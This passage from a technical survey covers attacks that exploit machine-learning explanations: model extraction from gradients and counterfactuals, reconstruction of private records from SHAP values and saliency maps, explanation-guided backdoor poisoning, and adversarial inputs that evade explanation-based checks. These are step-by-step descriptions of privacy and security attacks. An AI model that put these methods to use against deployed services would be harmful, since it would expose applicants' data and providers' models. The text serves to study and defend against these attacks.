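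The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the original and masked images. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The other penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{var}$, is the variance of the confidence drops across a batch of images, averaged over the three masking levels. If masking lowers confidence by 0.2 for every image in the batch, this penalty is zero. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties. Training begins with five ordinary passes through the data so that the network can learn the classes first.

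Sharma and colleagues tested TIER against the attack by Liu and colleagues, with the same seven explanation methods. They used ResNet-18 for four of the datasets and the smaller MobileNetV2 for OpenForensics, a collection of real and forged faces. Since they never tried both architectures on the same dataset, the effect of the architecture cannot be separated from that of the data.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, undefended | Test accuracy, TIER | Attack accuracy, undefended | Attack accuracy, TIER |
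|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 42% | 79–87% | 58–60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 77% | 62–66% | 53–56% |
| CINIC-10 | 63% | 62% | 71–74% | 53–56% |
| Traffic signs | 75% | 74% | 78–84% | 52–54% |
| OpenForensics | 70% | 67% | 68–70% | 53–55% |

The results at a 0.1% false-positive rate are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-100, the undefended networks exposed only 0.2% to 1.4% of members, much less than Liu and colleagues had found, so TIER had little to reduce. On the traffic signs, the share fell from between 12% and 37% to 0.15% or less with TIER. But that evaluation set had only 600 images, about half of them non-members, so a 0.1% rate allows no false positives.

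TIER's effect depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 7 to 9 reduced test accuracy on the traffic signs from 72% to 54%. TIER also made the explanations less faithful. Faithfulness correlation, which measures whether the pixels ranked highest are the ones that affect the output, was already low, at 0 to 0.11, and fell to between −0.07 and 0.04.

Sharma and colleagues argue that the maps remain useful to people because they still resemble the originals, with a cosine similarity above 0.80 for most methods. That is weak evidence, since two unrelated maps of random values between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The SmoothGrad maps scored only 0.13 to 0.23 on structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

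### Attackers that TIER has not faced

The penalties use only training images, which are all members. They make the model's response to members steadier without taking into account its response to non-members. On CIFAR-100, TIER reversed the difference between the two groups instead of removing it. With 10% of the pixels masked, the average divergence was 2.6 for members and 2.2 for non-members without TIER, and 0.12 and 0.18 with it.

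The overlap between the groups shrank at this level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, rose from 0.5 to 0.9. These distributions presumably describe averages over batches, because a value of 0.9 for single images would let an attacker reach 95% accuracy. Still, an attacker who knew about TIER could train shadow models with it and learn that members now respond less to light masking. Sharma and colleagues did not test such an attacker. Their closest experiment was an audit that trained a classifier on the defended network's own members and non-members. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.69, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

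The study did not compare TIER's results with the gap attack either. On CIFAR-100, the defended network was 74% accurate on its training images and 42% accurate on new ones, so the gap attack would be right 66% of the time, compared with 58% to 60% for the study's attack.

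## Using explanations to copy a model and to find adversarial inputs

Explanations can also help an attacker copy the model, an attack called model extraction. A copy has commercial value because it saves the attacker the cost of training. It may also let the attacker prepare adversarial examples, or test whether particular records were in the training data, without sending the provider more queries.

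### From one label to one gradient

When the lender's model returns only a yes-or-no label, each query reveals at most one bit, and an attacker has to find the decision boundary by trial and error. A probability reveals more because it gives the attacker one equation in the model's three unknown numbers, so three suitably chosen queries reveal the whole model.

One query is enough to copy the model if the service also returns a gradient. Suppose it returns the refused applicant's probability $p$ of 0.993 and its gradient, (0.020, 0.027). The gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the weights, so dividing it by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.00665, gives weights of 3 and 4, apart from rounding. The probability corresponds to a score of 5, so the constant must be 5 − 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = −5. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that this works for a linear model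 with any number of features. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, one gradient replaces 784 predictions.

Milli and colleagues extended the result to networks with one layer of hidden units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0).$$

Each of the $h$ hidden units computes a weighted sum of the $d$ inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. The surfaces where units switch on or off divide the input space into cells. The network is linear inside each cell, so its gradient is constant there.

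Take an invented network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = 5\max(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2,\, 0) - 2\max(x_2,\, 0).$$

The gradient is (3, 4) − (0, 2) = (3, 2) where both units are on, and (3, 4) where only the first is on. An attacker who finds two nearby points with these gradients can subtract one gradient from the other to get the second unit's weights, up to their sign. The algorithm finds each such change in gradient by repeatedly halving a line segment, then uses the network's outputs at $2h$ further points to determine the signs.

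Copying the network this way takes on the order of $h \log h$ gradient queries. With predictions alone, an attacker needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries, because the network has $dh + h$ parameters and each prediction gives one number. A network with $d = 784$ inputs and $h = 100$ hidden units has 78,500 parameters, and each gradient gives 784 numbers. An attacker could approximate the gradient by changing the inputs one at a time, but getting it directly takes about $d$ times fewer queries. The proof assumes exact gradients and no more hidden units than inputs.

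### Copying larger networks

For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy $\hat f$ to match the target's predictions and gradients together, by minimising

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\, \ell(f(x), \hat f(x)).$$

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 prediction queries. The same type of network on CIFAR-10 took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by only a factor of ten. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad made almost no difference to the attacker.

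Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise. With this noise on MNIST, the copy reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 prediction queries. Knowing the target's architecture sometimes mattered, since gradients hardly helped when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

These reductions in queries probably overstate how much an ordinary saliency map reveals. Milli and colleagues report copying a ten-class logistic regression with one query, but such a model has 7,840 weights and a single gradient has only 784 values, so each query presumably returned a gradient for all ten classes. A service might show only the gradient for the predicted class.

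MEGEX, an attack by Miura and colleagues, uses gradient explanations to copy a model without any real data. The attacker trains a generator to produce informative queries, which requires knowing how the target's output changes with its input. Gradients provide this information directly, whereas without explanations the attacker has to estimate it from many predictions. Oksuz and colleagues report in their review that the prediction-only method reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries. MEGEX matched that accuracy after 2.5 million queries and reached 91.61% after 20 million. The attack worked less reliably on CIFAR-10 with smoothed or averaged gradients, so processing the gradient limited it, unlike in the experiments by Milli and colleagues.

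### Copying from counterfactuals

A counterfactual shows where the decision boundary is, which is also why its distance from the original record can reveal membership. The refused applicant's nearest counterfactual lies just past (1.4, 0.2). Because the shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, the boundary must pass through (1.4, 0.2) perpendicular to the step (−0.6, −0.8), which makes it the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$. With this one exact counterfactual, an attacker can predict every decision the lender's model will make, though not its probabilities. If the lender's counterfactuals change only the debt, each gives one point on the line, so the attacker needs two counterfactuals.

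For a curved decision boundary, the attacker can train a copy on pairs of records and counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues did this on the Adult data with an attacker who knew only the separate distribution of each feature. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack reached about 93% fidelity (the share of inputs on which the copy and the target agree) with 1,000 queries.

Models trained on Adult are easy to imitate, so that 93% is less impressive than it sounds. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple attack without explanations reached 82% fidelity against logistic regression on Adult with the same query budget. The two studies used different attacks and models, so the 11-point difference is only a rough guide to what counterfactuals add. Oksuz and colleagues also report that the counterfactual attack, without knowledge of the data distribution, could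 outperform an older attack that had this knowledge and used eight times as many labels.

Training on these pairs can put the copied boundary in the wrong place. The refused applicant is at distance 1 from the boundary, while the counterfactual is barely past it, so a copy that draws its boundary halfway between them places it about half a unit too far into the refused region. DualCF, by Wang and colleagues, corrects this by requesting a counterfactual of the counterfactual. This second point lies just inside the refused region, so the attacker has a point close to the boundary on each side.

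An attacker can copy a decision tree exactly. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it divides the input space into boxes, each with a single decision. In the attack by Khouna and colleagues, the attacker asks for the nearest counterfactual within a chosen box. Its position reveals a threshold, where the attacker splits the box before repeating the process on each part. If a box contains no counterfactual, the decision is the same throughout. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack recovered trees and random forests exactly, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method. However, Magara and colleagues note that deployed services rarely let users restrict the search to a box of their choice.

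### Explanations that only guide the queries

AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by the review's three authors, uses LIME and SHAP explanations to choose which features of a record to change for the next query, then trains a copy on the target model's answers. Oksuz and colleagues report that the copy closely matched a logistic regression on breast-cancer data with 100 queries, but that the attack failed on images, where a single pixel means little. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes explanation-guided extraction as training a copy to match both predictions and explanations, which doesn't cover AUTOLYCUS because its copy doesn't have to reproduce explanations.

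Magara and colleagues tested the parts of AUTOLYCUS separately to see which ones helped. LIME ranks features and, for continuous features, gives the edges of the bins it sorts values into. For example, an explanation might show that debt between 1.2 and 2.0 counted against the applicant. AUTOLYCUS uses 1.2 and 2.0 as starting points for its next queries.

The study covered six tabular datasets and five types of model. Compared with choosing features at random, using SHAP's ranking lowered fidelity by an average of 0.16 percentage points, and using LIME's ranking lowered it by 0.64. Using LIME's bin edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on a dataset of crops. But by default LIME puts these edges at the quartiles of its background data, regardless of the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them.

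CUTPURSE, the study's own attack, does this. It also spreads its queries more widely and searches for the decision boundary between records with different predictions. The table shows fidelity for the main variants.

| Attack | Average over 30 models | Crops, logistic regression | Crops, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no bin edges | 68.8% | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| AUTOLYCUS with the service's ranking only | 69.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% |
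| AUTOLYCUS with the service's ranking and edges | 76.3% | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| Random features, attacker's own edges | 76.8% | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| CUTPURSE | 80.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |

The attacker needs very little data for this. On the crop data, bin edges calculated from one record per class, 17 records in all, worked as well as the service's edges against both models in the table. The service's edges did better, by about 5 points, only when the attacker had no data for most of the classes. CUTPURSE did worse than AUTOLYCUS on datasets with only categorical features, where bin edges have no real meaning.

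In this setting, the explanation leaked almost no additional information. This doesn't extend to gradients or to copies trained to match explanations. According to the review, Yan and colleagues trained image classifiers on the target's explanations as well as its predictions, which raised accuracy by about 1 point on MNIST and 9 points on CIFAR-10.

### Fewer queries to an adversarial example

Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, measured how much explanations help evasion, membership inference and extraction. Their evasion attacker can only query the model, so it has to estimate the gradient. Attackers usually do this by moving the image slightly in $B$ random directions, recording how the output changes, and averaging the directions, weighted by those changes. In a large image, almost every random direction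 is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For an image with $n$ values, the expected squared error of the estimate is $(n+1)/B$ times the squared length of the gradient, so large images need many queries.

If the service returns an explanation $e$ that resembles the gradient, the attacker can mix it into each random direction $u$:

$$u_b = \sqrt{\lambda}\, u + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, e.$$

A small $\lambda$ relies heavily on the explanation, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate if the explanation points the wrong way.

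Quan and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With 1,000 queries and access to the model's probabilities, the attack succeeded on 6.7% of images without an explanation and 76.7% with the gradient. When the service returned labels but not probabilities, and the attack could make larger changes to the images, it succeeded with 4,000 queries on 5.1% of images without an explanation and 98.3% with one. Withholding the probabilities gives little protection if the service still returns gradients.

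They attribute the roughly tenfold saving in queries to lower variance. But at $\lambda = 0.9$, the value used in the experiments, their formula predicts only about 19% less variance for a large image, which is too little to explain the saving. The formula assumes random directions far longer than the explanation, so the explanation is a tiny part of each mixture. If the attack used directions closer in length to the explanation, the explanation would contribute much more, which may be the real reason for the saving.

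Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation differ too much from the gradient to work this way. With these methods, the attacker trains a substitute model to match the target's prediction and explanation, then uses the substitute's gradient to guide the search. This cut the number of queries by a factor of two to three.

### Membership and extraction in the same study

For membership inference, Quan and colleagues kept the variance attack of Shokri and colleagues but computed explanations from the model's probabilities instead of its raw scores. In the lender's model, the gradient of the raw score is the same for every applicant, while the gradient of the probability varies. On CIFAR-10, the change raised the attack's accuracy from 51% to 70%. They say it consistently more than doubled the attack's advantage over guessing, but on the Texas data the advantage rose from 14 points to 23, or about 60%.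 An attack using the loss was still more accurate on all five datasets.

Explanations helped extraction on some datasets but not others. On CIFAR-10, matching gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy by 84%. Quan and colleagues value this saving at $2,100, assuming 25 cents per query. Figures from Choquette-Choo and colleagues imply a price of 25 cents for 2,500 queries, which would make the same saving worth 84 cents. On a Covid image dataset and on motion-sensor data, most explanations gave little or no benefit, and some made the copy worse.

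They attribute this to overfitting, which left the models for those two datasets with very small gradients on data like their training records. If so, overfitting would make membership inference easier but copying harder. However, a small gradient does not necessarily contain less information. The refused applicant's gradient of (0.020, 0.027), for example, revealed the weights 3 and 4 once the attacker divided it by $p(1-p)$. Quan and colleagues matched the raw gradients, which contribute almost nothing to the training loss when they are tiny. An attacker who rescaled them might do better if the service returned enough decimal places.

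### Attacking a copy offline

Once an attacker has an accurate copy, they can compute its gradients and search for adversarial examples without alerting the provider. Whether those examples transfer to the original model depends on where the copy puts its boundary. Suppose a copy of the lender's model has the right weights but a constant of −5.2. It places the refused applicant 0.96 from the boundary instead of 1. An attacker who moves the applicant 2% farther than the copy requires still gets a refusal from the real model, while one who moves 5% farther gets the loan. An attacker can therefore still use a slightly wrong copy by making slightly larger changes.

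The substitute-model attack by Quan and colleagues is the closest test of this chain. It uses explanations to build the substitute, then uses the substitute to find adversarial examples. But it keeps querying the target during the search, so it doesn't show how often an attack prepared entirely offline would succeed.

*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) tested membership inference using a copied model. The attacker sees only labels, not explanations, trains a copy, and measures each record's distance from the copy's decision boundary. On benchmarks including Purchase, Location and Texas, the paper reports accuracy within one percentage point of the same kind of attack on the target. Copying took about as many queries as testing 1% of the training records directly. With 10,000 training records and 2,500 queries per direct test, copying would take about 250,000 queries, so it would save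 queries only for an attacker who wants to test more than about 100 records.

This result is somewhat surprising, because a copy can agree with the target on almost every input and still lack the small bends in the decision boundary that reveal individual training records. The attack's stated rule is also odd, because it labels records near the boundary as members, whereas *OSLO* and most distance attacks assume that members lie farther away. Similar accuracy on the copy and the target shows that copying lost little, but not that distance is a strong signal in either model.

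*LoMime* borrowed its method of generating queries from AUTOLYCUS but left out the explanations. Magara and colleagues used explanations but measured only fidelity. The claim that explanations produce a better copy, which then allows more successful offline membership inference, is therefore inferred from separate experiments. This inference is plausible for gradients but weaker for feature rankings, which did not improve the copy.

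### Choosing a backdoor with explanations

Explanations can also help an attacker who contributes training data. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Giorgio Severi and colleagues, 2021) uses SHAP values to design a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the trained model give the attacker's chosen answer. SHAP helps the attacker find features and values that the classifier associates with harmless files. The attacker adds the pattern to harmless files, which enter the training data with correct labels. After training, malware carrying the same pattern can pass as harmless.

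XRand, a defence by Truc Nguyen and colleagues, uses local differential privacy to randomise which features each explanation reports as most important before the service releases it. The attacker then tends to choose a less effective pattern, while the explanation is meant to remain faithful to the model. But an attacker who can compute SHAP values on a substitute model doesn't need the service's explanations.

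### Defences against copying

Query limits work best against attacks such as MEGEX that need millions of queries. They can't stop an attacker who recovers a linear model from one gradient or a small network from ten gradients.

Withholding LIME's bin edges appears to work against AUTOLYCUS, whose fidelity on the crop logistic regression fell from 80% to 40%. It does nothing against CUTPURSE, which doesn't use explanations and still reached 92%. Hiding the whole explanation doesn't fully remove its benefit to an attacker either. Oksuz and colleagues describe XaMEA, an attack by Yan and colleagues in which the attacker derives explanations from the target's predictions and keeps part of the advantage.

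Adding noise to explanations has also done little to prevent copying. In a data-free attack by Yan and colleagues that used Grad-CAM or LIME, simple perturbations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. The copy also learns from predictions, which the noise doesn't affect, and training over many queries may average out much of the noise in the explanations.

Ezzeddine and colleagues instead generated counterfactuals under differential privacy. According to the review, ordinary counterfactuals increased the copy's agreement with the target model, while private ones brought it back towards the level reached without any counterfactuals. At best, this defence removes the advantage an attacker gains from explanations, and the attacker can still extract the model from its predictions. Differential privacy does not guarantee that the model stays secret. The protection here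 presumably comes from making the counterfactuals less precise, which may also give applicants worse advice.

Less detailed explanations protect against some attacks but not others. Quan and colleagues found that giving an attacker the gradient reduced the queries needed for evasion about tenfold, while giving only its absolute values reduced them two- to fivefold. LIME helped evasion even less, but it cut the queries needed to copy the MNIST model by about 90% and allowed the most accurate explanation-based membership attack on CIFAR-10, at 74%.

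## Reconstructing private inputs from explanations and from robust models

A reconstruction attack on the lender may expose a past customer whose loan helped train the model, or an applicant whose refusal the lender is now explaining. *Taming the Triangle*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, notes that model inversion often targets the data people supply when they use a model. An explanation can expose the applicant even if they were never in the training data and the model has memorized nothing, because the lender computes the explanation from the applicant's record.

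### Working backwards from a Shapley value

As the lender's SHAP report showed, an attacker who knows a linear model's weights and the average applicant can work backwards to the record. With exact Shapley values and independent features, the attribution for a feature with value $x$, weight $w$ and mean $\bar{x}$ is

$$\phi = w(x - \bar{x}).$$

For example, if the model's weight is 2 points per year of age and the average age is 30, a SHAP value of 24 for age means that the applicant is 30 + 24/2 = 42. If features are correlated, the value for age in some versions of SHAP also depends on the applicant's other features, so this calculation no longer gives the exact age.

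An attacker who doesn't know the weight or the mean can submit two invented applicants, aged 40 and 50, and get back values of 20 and 40. Only one straight line fits both points, and on that line a value of 24 corresponds to an age of 42. Toma proves the general case in *Evaluation of Attribute Inference Risk from Shapley Values and Countermeasures* (in Japanese). With $n$ features, $n+1$ suitably varied records are enough to fit a linear formula that recovers the original record exactly from any report. The proof does not cover features with a weight of zero, whose Shapley value is zero for everyone and so reveals nothing about the applicant's value for that feature. Toma and Hiroaki Kikuchi later published the exact-recovery result, which Oksuz and colleagues include in their review.

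Exact recovery also depends on the attacker fitting the right kind of model. In a small example with four features, Toma recovered a linear model's inputs exactly with linear regression. A decision tree trained on the same reports was off by 1.00 on average, although most of the true values lay between 0 and 2.

### Attacks through commercial explanation tools

Real models are rarely linear, and commercial tools estimate Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested whether reconstruction still works under these conditions. They trained their own models and explained them with Google's and Microsoft's cloud tools and IBM's open-source toolkit, which they ran locally. Google's tool estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature orderings, while the other two use a regression method. The attacker queries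 the model with their own inputs, then obtains another customer's report, which lists Shapley values but not the customer's data.

In one version of the attack, the attacker has data resembling the customers'. They request an explanation for each of their own records and train a small neural network to predict the record from its explanation. Luo and colleagues report that 100 queries were enough to recover features with an average error of about 10% of each feature's range.

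In the other version, the attacker has no data and sends random inputs. To recover a customer's income, the attacker finds at least 30 of these inputs whose Shapley values for income are closest to the one in the report, and averages their incomes. If those incomes span more than 40% of the possible range, the attacker makes no estimate. This works when the Shapley value rises or falls steadily with the feature, as it often does for features that strongly affect the model's output.

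The study's "success rate" is the share of features that get an estimate, even if the estimate is wrong. With 100 queries, this rate was between 28% and 95%, depending on the model and dataset, and the average error was about 14% of a feature's range. The table shows some of the rates for the different tools, which the study says were measured with 1,000 queries.

| Dataset and model | IBM | Microsoft | Google |
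|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, neural network | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| Bank marketing, boosted trees | 34% | 34% | 60% |
| Diabetes, neural network | 89% | 100% | 83% |
| Diabetes, boosted trees | 41% | 40% | 54% |

The attacker could estimate more features when the model was a neural network than when it used boosted trees, whose outputs change in many small jumps. The differences between companies are less certain, because the attacker may have sent more queries to Google's tool than to the others. Both Google figures for the diabetes data match, to four decimal places, results that the study reports elsewhere for 1,600 queries.

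The attack's real advantage is also probably smaller than the reported comparison suggests, because random guessing is a weak baseline. For a neural network trained on the Adult data, the attacker with similar data had an average error of 0.077 on features scaled from 0 to 1, compared with 0.193 for random guesses drawn from that data. On an age scale from 20 to 80, an error of 0.077 is about five years. If a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random guess is off by a third on average, while always guessing the middle is off by only a quarter.

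The attack's error also varies widely between features, which an average doesn't show. In a synthetic dataset where only 3 of 12 features affected the class, the error was 0.04 to 0.06 for those three and 0.12 to 0.13 for the rest. The features that matter most to a decision are the easiest to recover, and an explanation has to include them.

### How much one value reveals

Luo and colleagues estimate how much information a Shapley value contains about its feature as

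$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the spread of that feature's Shapley values across people and $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the typical sampling error. If the spread is four times the error, the value carries 2 bits, roughly enough to tell which quarter of its range the feature lies in. A provider could bring this to zero only by making the error as large as the differences between people, which would make the explanation useless.

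The formula assumes normal distributions and treats the customer's other features as fixed. In a model where features interact, those other features also change the Shapley value, so it reveals less about any single feature. Sampling error made little difference in practice. On credit-card data, removing an error equal to a fifth of the Shapley values' range raised the share of features with an estimate only from 47% to 48%.

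Researchers disagree about whether LIME leaks in the same way. Luo and colleagues found an average error of 0.188 with LIME on Adult, hardly better than random guessing, and concluded that their attacks were specific to Shapley values. Toma tested LIME on three datasets and four types of model. With 100 records to learn from, the attacker recovered 62% of features from LIME and 65% from Shapley values. With 1,600 records, the attacker recovered 83% from LIME and 77% from Shapley values. These rates include easy guesses, such as that a person in Adult comes from the United States, as most do, but LIME also beat random guessing in nearly every test. A plain LIME fit to the lender's linear score would return 3 and 4 for every applicant and reveal nothing about any of them. LIME can leak only where its coefficients vary with the record, which may explain why an attacker needs more examples to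 learn the relationship.

### Faces and hidden attributes

An explanation of an image prediction also shows where things are in the image. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks to rebuild a private image from a model's prediction and saliency map. In one demonstration, the target model recognised emotions in photographs of faces. A prediction such as "happy" contains little information about whose face it is, and reconstructions from predictions alone were poor and looked much the same for different people. Adding one saliency map improved them considerably, and several improved them further.

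An attack network that flattens the map into a list of numbers loses the information about which pixels are neighbours. Oksuz and colleagues report that reconstruction improved with a U-Net, whose shortcut connections carry spatial detail from the input map directly to the output image. Releasing separate maps for several classes increased the risk, because each map highlights different parts of the same face.

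Withholding the maps did not remove the threat, because Zhao and colleagues also improved reconstruction by training a substitute model to produce them. Standard similarity scores can misjudge the harm. For example, a reconstruction that reproduces only the background may score well, and a blurred but recognisable face may score badly. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether the reconstruction identifies the person.

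An attacker may want only one sensitive attribute. Vasisht Duddu and Antoine Boutet trained classifiers to infer race or sex from attributions, using four datasets and four types of target model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the classifiers inferred these attributes better from explanations than from predictions, even when the developers had left the attribute out of both the training data and the input. Adding the prediction to the explanation did not consistently help, and sometimes made the inference worse.

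Deleting an attribute leaves behind the features that correlate with it. Suppose a lender deletes sex from its data but keeps occupation and working hours, which differ between men and women in its records. The attributions for those two features will also differ on average, and an attacker can learn the pattern. The prediction combines all the attributions into one number, which hides much of the pattern.

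The accuracy of such an attack also needs a baseline for comparison. If 70% of applicants are men, an attacker who always guesses "man" is right 70% of the time without any explanation. An attacker who already knows an applicant's occupation and working hours may learn nothing more from the attributions. The harm is greatest when the attacker has only the report.

### Why robust gradients look like the data

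Adversarial training can make membership inference easier, and it also changes a model's input gradients. In an ordinary image classifier, these gradients often look like noise, while in an adversarially trained one they tend to follow the outlines of the object in the image. Researchers have welcomed this as an improvement in explainability because a person can see what the model responds to.

For a linear score without a constant, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the reason is geometric. A record's distance from the decision boundary, $|w \cdot x|/\|w\|$, is also the length of its projection onto the gradient, $w$. With weights (3, 4), the record (2, 1) has a score of 10 and lies 10/5 = 2 from the boundary. The largest possible distance for any weights is the record's own length, about 2.24, which requires weights that point along (2, 1) or directly away from it. So the model that best protects this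 record against small changes has a gradient that is a scaled copy of the record. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann et al., 2019) shows that this link is exact for linear models and weaker in neural networks.

Robust training also removes the noise. For example, a linear classifier of four-pixel images might have weights limited to between −1 and 1. The pixel values, multiplied by the class label (1 or −1) and averaged over the training data, are 0.8, 0.6, 0.02 and −0.03. The first two pixels belong to the object, and the others are nearly empty background. Ordinary training that maximises the average margin uses every difference, however small, and ends with weights of (1, 1, 1, −1). If attackers can change each pixel by 0.1, they can reduce the margin through the background pixels by more than those pixels add. The best weights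 are then (1, 1, 0, 0), so the gradient shows only the object.

### Rebuilding training images from robust models

Someone who wants to see what a class looks like can start from a grey image and follow the gradient to raise that class's score. In the four-pixel example, this search changes the background as much as the object when run on the ordinary model, but changes only the object when run on the robust model. Felipe Mejia and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, found the same contrast in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tried a plain gradient search, a search at several image scales and an attack with a generative network. Such searches mostly find meaningless patterns that ordinary networks classify confidently, but they produced recognisable images when run against adversarially trained networks.

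A recognisable picture of a ship is weak evidence that the attack has exposed any particular training photograph. The robust weights in the example follow the class average, and would do so even with unlimited training data and no overfitting. This leak therefore differs from membership leakage, which depends largely on how much less robust the model is on unseen data than on its training data. Revealing the class average is harmless for ships, but in a face-recognition model where each class is one person, it reveals that person's face. A stricter test for leakage of individual photographs would check whether the reconstructions resemble training images more closely than they resemble unseen images of the same class.

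Jingyang Zhang, Yiran Chen and Hai Li (2022) get closer to recovering individual records in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*. In federated learning, hospitals or phones keep their data and send a central server only the parameter changes computed from them. If the lender's refused applicant, at (2, 1), were a training record labelled a bad risk, the gradient of the loss would be −0.0067 × (2, 1) for the weights and −0.0067 for the constant. Dividing the weights' gradient by the constant's gives exactly (2, 1).

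In a deep network, the same division at the last layer returns the image's internal features instead of its pixels, so the attacker still has to find an image that produces those features. Robust features make this easier because tiny, meaningless changes to an image affect them less, so an image with matching features is more likely to look like the original. Computing one update from many images normally protects them by mixing their gradients, but Zhang and colleagues report accurate reconstructions from adversarially trained models even with large batches. Torp and colleagues also reported in 2026 that robust models are more exposed to image reconstruction.

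### Protecting the applicant as well as the training data

Differentially private training limits what a model reveals about the people whose records trained it, but it gives no such guarantee to the refused applicant, whose record is an input to the finished model. Measures against overfitting can make the applicant's features easier to reconstruct. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved the reconstruction of customers' features in most of the tests by Luo and colleagues. They suggest that dropout smooths the model, which makes the relationship between features and Shapley values easier to invert.

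Coarsening the reports by restricting each Shapley value to 5, 10 or 20 levels made the attack without data less accurate but hardly affected the attack that uses similar data. With 14 features, even 5 levels allow about 6 billion different reports, so two customers will rarely receive the same one. Releasing values for only the most important features limits how many features the attacker can recover, but doesn't make the recovery less accurate. On the Adult dataset, the average error was 0.082 when the report covered a fifth of the features and 0.091 when it covered all of them.

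Luo and colleagues argue that differential privacy cannot protect the explained record, because any two applicants would have to receive nearly indistinguishable explanations. DPGD-Explain applies differential privacy to the data used to fit a local explanation, which is a different guarantee. *Experimental Evaluation of Record Reconstruction Risk for DPGD-Explain* (Toma and Kikuchi, 2024, in Japanese) found that the method's noise reduced reconstruction of the explained record but did not prevent it. At a privacy parameter of 10, the noisy explanations had a correlation of −0.12 with the noise-free ones, so they contained almost no information about the model.

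Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) report that explanation methods with known privacy attacks generally lack defences. Until better ones exist, a provider can control who gets the reports. Oksuz and colleagues recommend requiring authentication for stored reports, giving staff access only to the reports they need, encrypting them in storage and in transit, limiting how long the provider keeps them, and logging who opens them. Query limits are a poor substitute, because an attacker can learn the relationship from 100 queries about invented people and then needs only one leaked report.

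For the lender, this means giving a SHAP report the same protection as the application form. Deleting the form after two years achieves little if the report stays in an analyst's folder for ten. Removing the applicant's data from a report before sending it to an outside auditor does not make the report anonymous, since the remaining SHAP values may be enough to reconstruct that data. The lender also can't recall a report that an applicant has posted online to complain about a refusal, so it helps if the applicant's copy gives the main reasons in words and leaves out the numbers.

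## Adversarial inputs that change the prediction and keep the explanation

Explanations might also help a defender catch adversarial examples. If a model diagnoses skin cancer from a photograph and its saliency map highlights the ruler next to the mole, a doctor has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, even though the photograph looks normal. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes this idea and gives a supporting example, in which an ordinary adversarial image produces a map clearly different from the original's. The paper then presents an attack that defeats this check by controlling both the prediction and the explanation.

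### Why a normal explanation proves little

An attack can leave an explanation unchanged even when the attacker makes no effort to preserve it. The gradient of the lender's linear score is (3, 4) everywhere, so the refused applicant who types 1.388 and 0.184 into the form gets the loan and the same gradient explanation as before. The SHAP values do change, from 3 and 2 to 1.16 and −1.26, but they don't look suspicious. They describe someone with slightly more debt than average and few late payments, which matches the form. A defender would need the original input to see the change, and usually doesn't have it.

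Explanations of non-adversarial inputs can also look wrong. In the two-unit network from the model extraction example, the gradient is (3, 2) when the second input is just above zero and (3, 4) when it is just below. Moving the point (2, 0.01) to (2, −0.01) lowers the score only from 6.02 to 5.96, but the explanation now ranks the second feature first instead of the first feature. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned this into an attack by searching for small changes to an image that alter its attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Versions of the attack lower the ranking of the most important pixels, shift the centre of the map or move the importance to a region the attacker chooses.

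When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, added random noise to handwritten digits, the predicted probability barely changed but the explanations varied considerably, most of all for LIME and occlusion. A monitor that treats every unusual explanation as an attack would therefore raise many false alarms.

### One objective for the prediction and the explanation

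Zhang and colleagues' attack, ADV², looks for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

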